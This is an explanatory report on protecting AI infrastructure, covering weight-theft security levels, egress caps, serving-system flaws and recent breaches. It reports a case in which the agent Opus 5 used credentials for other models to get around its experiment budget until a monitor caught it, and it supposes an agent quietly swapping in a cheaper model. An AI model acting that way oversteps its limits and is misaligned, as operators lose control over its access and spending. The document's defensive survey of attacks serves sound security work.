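# Protecting AI infrastructure: security controls, red-teaming and fail-safe design

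## What is AI infrastructure, and what does it need protection from?

AI infrastructure is the hardware, software, networks, data stores and credentials (passwords, keys and login tokens) that developers use to train, test and serve AI models. Training a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of processors. The trained model then runs as a service that answers requests over the internet. Intruders can attack the infrastructure at any stage, and it also fails without being attacked. Engineers protect it with security controls, which keep intruders out or limit what they can do; red-team exercises, in which authorized attackers look for weaknesses; and fail-safe designs, which keep a fault from causing a disaster.

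### From training cluster to running service

Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training data. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 server machines, or nodes, with 504 GPUs in total; 60 nodes are used for training and 3 are spares. In every training step, each node calculates how the weights should change, and then the nodes combine their results over a fast internal network. None can continue until all have finished, so one slow machine delays the whole job. Separate physical networks carry shared-storage and management traffic. The builders separated the networks to prevent interference, but this also helps security because an intruder on one network does not automatically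 reach the others.

A scheduler assigns jobs to machines. In the clusters that *MoFa* (2025) describes, it also detects when a GPU or a node has failed, moves that part of the job elsewhere and restarts the training processes. They restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint holds the weights, the internal state of the training algorithm, the state of the random-number generators and a step counter, and a run on 512 GPUs should save one every five to ten minutes. Checkpoints make training more reliable but also create a security risk, because a complete checkpoint contains the complete model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small records of recent changes in the training machines' memory, for fast recovery, and full copies in remote storage, which would then need as much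 protection as the cluster.

After the first long training run, developers alternate between fine-tuning and evaluation. Much of this work now concerns agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a system in which one program runs the training, another starts and manages the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) where the model tries things out, and a third manages what the model sees at each turn. At this stage, the cluster is executing commands that a half-trained model wrote. Evaluation jobs also need keys to other services, which attackers want to steal. Intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, took secrets of this kind, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

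Once the model is in service, a request first goes to a gateway, which checks the caller's key, applies usage limits and passes the request to the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes answers. Logs record what happened. A big provider runs many copies of the model on different hardware. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses three families of chips and splits each model over tens of chips or more, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues that this serving side is far easier to control than the model, since the operator sees every request and can use predictable tools such as rate limits and address blocks. That is true of requests that come through the gateway, but these tools do little against someone who has reached the machines behind it.

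### What is worth stealing or breaking

| Stage | Worth stealing | Worth altering or breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cluster | Training data, checkpoints, training methods, computing time | The data, the weights, the progress of the run |
| Testing | Unreleased weights, test questions and answers, keys to other services | The test results on which a release depends |
| Gateway | Customers' keys and account details | Availability of the service |
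| Inference engine | Weights, users' prompts during processing, computing time | Correct output, availability |
| Logs and monitoring | Stored prompts, login tokens | The operators' view of their own machines |

Some attackers want computing power rather than the model itself. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a 2026 campaign that hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the victims appeared to run AI gateways or model servers. Other attackers steal access to models and leave the owner with the bill. TechRadar cites a Google report in which one group cost its victims more than $100,000 this way.

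Logs are easy to overlook when securing AI infrastructure. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that Vyro AI, a maker of image and chat apps, left a server with 116 gigabytes of live logs open to the internet. The logs held users' prompts, along with tokens that would have let a stranger take over the users' accounts.

Security engineers sort such harms under three properties, and OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information. An attacker violated it at NEAR AI, a company that hosts models, by exploiting a flaw in an inference engine. The attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

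Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists backdoor poisoning as one violation. An attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the finished model malfunctions when a later input contains that pattern.

Availability means timely and reliable access. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers with their monitoring open to the internet. An outsider could have crashed the monitoring program on hundreds of them and perhaps slowed training or serving on the same machine.

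These properties do not fully cover generative AI, so Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse", in which someone prompts the model to do harmful work that its developer tried to prevent. This can happen while the weights stay secret and unaltered and the service stays up.

### Attack, accident or unauthorized model action

An attack is a deliberate attempt by a person, or a program acting on a person's behalf, to steal, alter or disrupt something. An accident is unintended and results from a bug, a wrong setting or a failing chip. An unauthorized model action occurs when an AI system uses its access to do something that its operators did not permit and no outsider told it to do. Operators have to be ready for all three, and they often cannot tell from the symptoms which one they have.

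In August and September 2025, three accidental faults made Claude give some bad answers. A routing error initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. A faulty setting on one family of chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic writes that the overlapping faults looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules, which protect confidentiality, also slowed the repair of this integrity failure because they kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

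An attacker could produce much the same effect. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, engineers at the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of a running server, and the model then advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The user would have noticed nothing unusual. The demonstration required access to the data centre's network and certain protections to be switched off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two outside experts found the work credible. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it does not show that anyone has carried it out on a real service.

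*RSIGym* (2026) describes a small, well-observed case of unauthorized model action, from experiments in which an AI agent does AI research on a fixed budget. In one run the agent, Anthropic's Opus 5, found the credentials for its own model in its working environment, checked that requests made with them did not count against the budget, and tried them on about 14 models. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents. Nobody had broken in and nothing had malfunctioned. This case did not lead to bad answers, but a hypothetical agent with the job of cutting a service's costs and the right to change its settings could cause them by quietly swapping in a cheaper model.

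Engineers need to know whether an incident was an accident, an attack or an AI agent's unauthorized action because each requires a different response. After an accident, they undo the faulty change. If they do only that after an attack, the intruder still has the stolen password. If an agent was responsible, they have to remove the access it used and investigate why it behaved that way, since another copy may do the same. The classification can also differ between the parties involved. If an agent breaks into another company's servers on its own initiative, the break-in is an unauthorized model action for the agent's operator and an attack for the victim.

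### The kinds of protection and their vocabulary

Before choosing protections, a defender needs a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do. A login page stops a stranger who scans the internet for free GPUs, but not an employee with a valid password, and a foreign intelligence service may find a way round it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should not allow. It is called a zero-day if attackers use it before the software's maker has a fix, because the defenders had zero days to prepare. Zero-days are rare, and many break-ins don't need one. Tom's Hardware notes that the cryptocurrency miners probably got into one widely used gateway through a flaw whose fix had been out since April.

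Security controls are measures, such as passwords, encryption and alarms, that prevent, limit or detect unauthorized access or action. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, sorts them into fifteen families and marks the stages of a system's life where each applies (design, development, deployment and operation). RAND applies eleven of the fifteen at every stage, reasoning that a gap at any point can undermine the rest. It starts runtime monitoring only at deployment. The Opus 5 episode is a reason to start earlier, because it happened in a research experiment and live monitoring caught it.

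Common controls include least privilege, sandboxes, egress control and guardrails. NIST's *least privilege* defines the term as restricting users and programs to the minimum access that their tasks require. Opus 5 had more than that minimum, because it needed a key to one model and had a key that opened others. A sandbox isolates untrusted code. The idea behind it goes back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. Egress control limits what data may leave a network, where they may go and how fast. Guardrails, which are more specific to AI, are checks around a model that block or alter certain inputs, outputs or actions, such as a filter that stops an answer with instructions for making a weapon.

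Red-teaming is an authorized attack on a system by people or programs whose task is to find its weaknesses. AI developers rely heavily on it because they lack security proofs. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that many defences are used simply because they seem to work. Testing also corrects wrong guesses about ordinary software. Help Net Security reports that Lava's researchers, who were outsiders and not a hired red team, first blamed careless operators for the crash-prone monitoring pages, then ran Nvidia's official version unmodified and got the same behaviour.

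Fail-safe systems are designed on the assumption that something will break, so that they do little or no harm when it does. Large training clusters of some sizes have a failure every few hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese company behind TikTok that identifies the type of fault, isolates the faulty machine, and replaces it with a spare already set up to take over, so the training run loses some minutes of work instead of all its progress.

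Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when a protection fails. If a guardrail crashes, the service can fail closed, which makes it unavailable to everyone, or fail open, which lets every answer through unchecked and exposes whatever the guardrail was protecting. Security engineers usually prefer to fail closed, following a principle that *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* words as basing access "on permission rather than exclusion": anything not expressly allowed is forbidden. A physical door can combine both behaviors. An emergency exit, the example in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, keeps outsiders out at all times but lets insiders leave in an emergency.

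### What is different about AI

Most of this would apply to a bank or a hospital, but an AI developer has nearly its whole business in a single file, the model's weights. RAND calls the weights the core intellectual property and operational logic of the system. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief still needs accelerators to run the model, and it will become outdated. Know-how is worth more for building the next model, and RAND ranks such methods among the most strategically valuable assets in the field in a separate report on algorithmic insights.

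The hardware is expensive, scarce and often shared. Help Net Security reports that the roughly 12,000 GPUs Lava could see from the internet were worth an estimated $100 million. Some were in rented data centres, where the provider and the customer each control part of the machine and either can leave it exposed. At one provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed all the exposed GPU monitors. Scarcity also makes spares costly, and the 63-node cluster had only three.

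Much of the software is new. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder reports that many AI tools ship with no login required, and that many operators had put them online without changing the default settings. Intruder also concluded that AI infrastructure had worse security than any other software it had investigated, a claim to treat with some caution because the company sells security services. Its finding about missing logins is more credible because it traced them to the projects' source code.

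Reading a model's code also doesn't reveal how the model will behave. That code is fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A maliciously altered number looks like any other. Even bugs in the software around the model can be hard to identify. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Models now also act on networks as agents. An agent composes its instructions as it works, whereas someone had written the instructions for Saltzer and Schroeder's borrowed program in advance, even though that program might have been malicious. The agent often holds valid keys, and its operators want it inside the network. NIST therefore plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents working together in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a set of security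 guidelines still in development.

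## How are model weights protected from theft?

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, usage limits or logs, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Running a stolen model also costs much less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. The report also introduced a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that later work builds on.

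### Attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. Some are routine, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Others, such as planting a job candidate, reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions or seizing the building by force, need a spy agency or an army. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 against real systems of some kind. A developer has to close every route its likely attackers can take, because a defense against one route, such as strong encryption, doesn't stop an attacker who uses another, such as bribing an engineer.

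An attacker's resources largely determine which routes they can take. RAND sorts operations into five "operational capacities" based on the people, time and money involved, and pairs each with a security level.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Upper size of that attack | Main controls it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, login with more than a password |
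| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracked copies, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Few central copies, no direct reading of weights, two-person approval |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones nearby |
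| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation or special-purpose hardware, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The capacities classify operations rather than the organizations that run them. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind in a year but only a handful of the fifth. A developer's exposure therefore depends on both how badly a state wants its model and how skilled that state is.

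The experts also estimated how likely a single operation using each vector is to succeed against an ordinary technology company, where success means making progress towards the weights rather than obtaining them. For bribery, they gave amateurs at most a 20% chance, crime syndicates 60 to 80%, and top-priority state operations more than 80%. For exploiting extra, less secure copies of the data, they gave amateurs 20 to 40% and standard state operations more than 80%. These figures are rounded judgements, not measured frequencies, and the experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about states. RAND used the scores to place the controls, so a defence against a vector first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker has a better than 20% chance of succeeding with that vector.

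The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a reputable cloud provider and sensible settings. SL2 applies the same basics without gaps. For example, staff devices must get security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. These deadlines are aimed at break-ins like the one by the cryptocurrency miners, who probably used a flaw with a published fix. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

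At SL3, defenders assume an attacker already has an employee's account or knows of an unreported flaw. They screen people with access to the weights every six months, and they hire an elite outside red team and give it the source code and employee credentials. They may also set out honeypots, decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that employees have no reason to open, though many of RAND's experts thought these were ineffective.

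SL4 moves the most critical protections from software into hardware and calls for a security team of about 100 people with a veto over product decisions. At SL5, security takes priority over uptime, and if staff lose a decryption key, the data cannot be recovered.

RAND also calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. Testers therefore attack each one separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer does. RAND asks for so many layers because a state may hold a stock of zero-days and use several at once.

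### Fewer copies, fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs the full set of protections, so deleting some copies is often the easiest way to improve security. Under SL2, researchers may copy the weights between servers if someone tracks the copies. Under SL3, researchers may not do this, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

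SL3 also prohibits standing access, which is permission that stays valid even when its holder isn't using it. A thief who steals an account with standing access can use it at any hour. If permissions expire, the thief has to request a renewal, which may raise suspicion. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly in an isolated room, and 100 run their own code on them under an output limit. Some of its experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

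Most of these people never read the weights, but send work to a service that uses them and returns only the result. The service has to be very restrictive, because even a harmless-looking function can leak the whole model. For instance, if a function returns one chosen weight, someone could copy the model by calling it enough times. RAND proposes an interface for fine-tuning that accepts inputs and training signals at the two ends of the model and never shows the numbers in between. People who need more freedom can run any code under a strict output limit, or work in a room with no network connection and no way to carry storage devices in or out.

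At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to the software that guards the weights before it takes effect, and no "force" command or back door may skip this step. This stops a single dishonest employee, but it is less effective against an intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops and can propose a change on one and approve it on the other overnight. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours, so that other people can see the change and block it.

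Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, unless the thief also gets the key. The weights are more vulnerable during use, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which decrypts and processes the weights inside a sealed-off part of the chip, though in 2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

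At RAND's SL4, the developer keeps the weights in a separate room or building with a few controlled connections. Technicians remove the machines' cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts and fill their USB ports with glue. They also test the isolation by running a program inside that tries to copy itself and contact the internet. For SL5, RAND lets the developer either cut the network off completely or keep the weights in a tamper-proof device that runs and fine-tunes the model but has no function for releasing them. Banks and certificate authorities already use such devices, called hardware security modules, for cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of none built for a large AI model.

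### The arithmetic of an egress cap

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so an egress cap, which limits how fast data can leave, can make them slow to steal. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A night shift could miss a two-hour theft, but the monitoring team would have many chances to detect one that took three months.

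RAND's suggested caps are much lower still. At SL4, all network connections out of the protected area may together carry at most 5% of the weights' size per year. Hardware enforces this limit, for example with a cable that cannot carry more. The SL3 cap is 1% per year, but it applies only to servers where researchers run their own code.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which halves the file size in the example above. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough for some dangerous abilities.

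| Rate of outgoing data | Whole model (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 5% of the model's size per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% of the model's size per year | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |

RAND advises calculating a cap as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. It adds that the approach may stop working altogether if small models become dangerous enough to need protection.

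Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem. For the 1-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second. RAND puts human reading speed at no more than about 100 bits a second, so roughly 125 people could read answers at once. A popular chatbot would need a much looser cap or a great many separately capped copies, all of which somebody has to guard. Under a looser cap, a thief can hide stolen data among the answers to customers. Caps therefore suit research servers, where a few people read a few results, much better than public services. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps, which some called incredibly useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

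A cap also has to cover all channels together, and it has to be lower than the sum of the individual quotas. As an example for SL3, RAND suggests giving up to 50 researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month each. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year without exceeding any quota. That is enough to take the complete 4-bit copy in ten months, and it is far above the 1% that RAND suggests for total output.

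Network caps don't apply to an insider authorized to approve a copy, or to someone who walks out with a drive. For a completely isolated SL5 network, RAND therefore counts every form of export, including paper and disks, and allows a total of 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, someone could still export a 4-bit copy of the weights in ten months, so most of the protection has to come from other controls. Several people must review each export, and no storage device that leaves may hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

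### Training methods, and a standard for SL5

Training methods are more useful than weights to a thief who has the computing power and engineers to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. According to the paper, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

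A method is much harder to protect than a file because it exists in code, slides, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a colleague can give it away in conversation. Limiting how much data can leave the network doesn't help when a leak can be two sentences long. The new list has 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from the weights report. Six are specific to methods, including former employees, people who draw out information in friendly talk, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The 20 experts who took part considered this kind of human spying the most serious threat. They also judged that amateurs could exploit several vectors, such as badly configured systems and former employees.

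The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover the same five kinds of attacker, and their main principle is that no one person should know everything. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments with member lists, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, a drawback in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, while ISL5 bans remote work, restricts travel and lists on-site living quarters among its measures. A developer could aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

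RAND's description of SL5 left much of the engineering unspecified. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns that description into requirements for data centres. It is an overlay, a set of additions and exact settings for an existing catalogue of controls, in this case NIST's SP 800-53. It contains 43 controls and aims to protect against nation states by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to arrange. NIST's own overlays for AI are a separate, slower project, and in early 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on an outline.

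The standard describes a network with no outside connections that contains smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. An enclave holds the weights and every system that has to read them for training, inference or research into how the model works internally. Code may enter and answers may leave, but outgoing bandwidth is limited, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. AI models run autonomous experiments in the surrounding network, outside the enclaves, which keeps research agents separate from the weights.

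Each enclave must fit into a single facility, and no direct link may join two enclaves. This seriously restricts developers that want to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. One speculative solution is to carry a day's worth of updates between buildings on disks, but the standard leaves the problem unresolved.

### What developers report, and known thefts

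In 2026, Anthropic reported that it blocks outbound traffic by default and has cut standing access, and OpenAI reported added protection and encryption for its weights. These measures fit RAND's recommendations, but the companies' own accounts don't establish which of RAND's security levels either company meets. For instance, blocking outbound traffic by default doesn't limit how much data can be sent to permitted destinations. From SL2 up, RAND calls for a security test by an accredited outside firm, and the published scope and results of such a test would be better evidence than a list of controls.

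By mid-2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites reports of leaks involving a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Since then, intruders have taken customers' weights from Fireworks AI. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because thieves copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

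### Is strict protection possible, and worth its cost?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that no developer could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against any attacker. Nobody can settle this disagreement from public evidence, since such operations are secret.

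The lower levels are still worth pursuing despite the doubt about SL5, because most attackers are not states with a billion dollars to spend. Delaying a thief also helps when models age quickly. If methods keep improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, by the time a thief has spent 20 months extracting a model, others could train an equivalent one with about a sixth of the original computing power. Planning for SL5 still has to start early, because an isolated data centre takes years to build.

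Security measures already hinder research at SL3. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, which none of its proposed interfaces gives outside an isolated room. Better interfaces would reduce this conflict but not remove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed that the high security levels cost a lot and that strong attackers make them necessary, but disagreed about whether a particular developer's secrets justify the expense. That seems the right question, and the answer may differ between models, since an old model with well-known abilities hardly needs an enclave.

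### Copying a model through its answers

All these controls are meant to stop someone from stealing the weights, but a competitor can also send a model many questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. A related attack, model extraction, uses the answers to calculate some of the original model's weights. RAND cites a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered part of a production language model this way.

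No cap on outgoing data can prevent distillation without also cutting off customers, because distillation uses the same answers that customers pay for. RAND instead suggests controls at the gateway. The operator limits the number of requests per account and looks for unusual volumes or patterns of questions, both within each account and across all accounts, since an attacker may spread the work over many fake users. At SL4, the operator also alters the answers slightly at random, for example by adding noise to the word probabilities that some services report. A heavy customer can look much like someone patiently distilling the model, and RAND regards these defences as less reliable than ordinary security controls.

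Weights are still worth stealing even when a model can be distilled. Distillation requires a model to start from, computing power for training and a very large number of answers from the original, and the result usually falls short of the original. A thief with the weights has the original at once, can retrain it to remove its safety training, and makes no further requests that anyone could detect. The difference is greatest for an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot query it to distil it but can still steal its weights.

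## How is a model-serving system secured against intruders?

A public model has to accept requests from strangers, so its operator can't disconnect it from the network the way RAND recommends for the best-protected weights. The serving system also holds keys to other services and customers' prompts, which often contain source code and passwords. In the breaches that companies disclosed in late 2026, intruders mostly took this kind of material. Several of the hosts involved ran open models, whose weights anyone can download.

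### The path of a request

The customer's program sends a prompt over an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. Since a chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces it, the pattern of packets varies with the subject. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) describes Whisper Leak, a Microsoft experiment in which someone watching only the encrypted traffic could tell whether a chat was about a chosen topic. The success rate was over 98% for models from six companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Adding random filler of varying length obscures the pattern but adds some traffic.

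The program also sends a key that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who finds the key can usually use it from anywhere. In June 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon cloud key on the code-sharing site GitHub as a test. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, attackers tried the key within minutes, and about 40 days later they ran more than 75,000 prompts through it in two days. Amazon noticed the leak on the first day but restricted the key only after five weeks. A key that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before the heavy use began. If a key also works for only one model and has a fixed daily spending limit, a thief can't do much with it even while it is valid.

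Many requests then pass through a router, which forwards them to one of several companies that run models. OpenRouter does this as a public service, and some firms run a gateway such as LiteLLM on their own machines. The gateway stores a key for every provider it uses, so an intruder can gain more by breaking into it than into any one account. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM that copied the database tables containing these keys, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. They had got in with a master key that somebody put in a public code repository in May and nobody revoked, and they also had a project owner's GitHub token with much broader rights than necessary. Microsoft (2026) describes a related intrusion into RAGFlow, a tool that answers questions using a company's documents. That intrusion put provider keys at risk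 as administrators entered them.

Providers usually run requests from many customers on the same accelerators, because GPUs work most efficiently on batches. The serving engine keeps customers' data separate by tracking which data belong to which request, and a bug in that tracking can send one customer's text to another. Providers can isolate customers more strongly by giving each one its own virtual machine or its own hardware. This costs more because one customer's idle GPUs can't serve another.

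Accelerator memory holds the model's weights, the prompts in progress and many intermediate results. When a request ends, the system reuses the space, and the next program may be able to read the old contents unless they are overwritten first. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* describes how the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in early 2024 with LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovered parts of another user's chat from a shared GPU. Operators therefore need to clear memory before it passes from one customer to the next.

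Logs are the last place where prompts and answers need protection. Operators use logs for repairs, billing and catching abuse, including the slow distillation that RAND's gateway controls are meant to detect. Much of this work needs only account names, times and volumes, so operators can delete the text itself after a short period. Some providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), which means they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing. Under ZDR, a prompt is still visible while the system processes it, and the customer normally cannot check that the provider keeps its promise.

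### Four recurring flaws

Serving software often has a separate management interface through which operators start jobs and change settings. Ray, a program for running AI jobs across many servers, shipped with no login on this interface because its makers considered security the user's responsibility. Attackers breached thousands of Ray servers in early 2024, according to SC Media. In a 2026 case that Microsoft investigated, attackers probably exploited an exposed interface of Kestra, a tool that runs sequences of automated tasks. They then explored the containers on the machine, installed a cryptocurrency miner and collected data. Operators can prevent most such break-ins by making the interface reachable only from an internal network. The interface still needs a login, since an intruder may already be inside that network.

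A second flaw is in how machines exchange data. Serialization turns an object in one program's memory into a string of bytes, from which another program can rebuild it. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run during rebuilding, so a program that loads a stranger's pickle also runs the stranger's code. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo reported that serving software from Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Modular, along with the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, had unsafely loaded pickles from network connections. Programmers had copied the faulty lines from one project to the next, so a fix in one left the others vulnerable. The lasting remedy is to use a format that can hold only data, such as Safetensors for weights. Similar formats exist for messages between machines.

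Containers are the usual way to run several customers' programs on one server. A container packages a program with its own files but shares the server's operating system, so a flaw in the shared part can let the program escape the container. Wiz, a cloud security company, found such a flaw in July 2025 in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to GPUs. The software ran one step with full administrator rights but used a setting that came from the container. A customer could have built a container that exploited this to take over the server and read the other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix, but cloud providers had to install it on each machine, and Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system.

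The fourth flaw comes from reusing work between prompts. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so engines cache the intermediate results for that opening and reuse them to produce the first word of the answer sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guessed opening and infer from a quick answer that another customer recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues tested for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) by comparing response times for prompts that should and should not be in the cache. They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI, and some changed their systems afterwards. The attacker has to guess the text first, so this leak is better for confirming a suspicion than for reading unknown prompts. A separate cache for each customer closes the leak and loses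 little speed, because most repeated openings come from the same customer.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Good controls along the request path are of limited use if an intruder can enter elsewhere. The model host Fireworks AI rented machines for its own research and development from an outside cloud provider. That provider had a security problem on 23 October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which summarizes Fireworks' statement of 9 November. The next day, intruders used the access they had gained there to enter Fireworks' development systems and start their own job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the activity that day. It says the affected data included billing information without card numbers, details of customers' resources, datasets and model weights. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that the company believes the attackers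 wanted money and may have planned to sell access to models.

It is unclear how many breaches there were. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, calls this the second data leak at Fireworks in two months, after one in October. Fireworks also said that someone used internal credentials without authorization, exposing some customers' environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include keys. This could be the October breach or another part of the latest one. Either way, the development systems gave access to real customer data. Development machines often have looser rules than production machines because engineers need to try things out, so it is better to keep customers' data and working keys off them.

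Notion, which makes a notes and documents app, used Fireworks to generate some answers with open models and to sort users' AI queries for its Insights statistics feature. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives Notion's timeline. Fireworks told its partners of unauthorized access on the evening of 2 November, and at first the incident seemed to involve only artificial test data. Notion disconnected the service the next morning and deleted its files there. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real records might be affected, and a confirmed list followed on 8 November, 15 days after Fireworks had noticed the intruders.

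The stolen chat transcripts came from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most records lacked author names and workspace numbers but contained everything users had typed. A password or a customer's name in the text can therefore reveal whose record it is. Notion told affected customers to change any credentials they had pasted into chats. They have to do this at the service that issued each credential, because a stolen key still works after the transcript is deleted.

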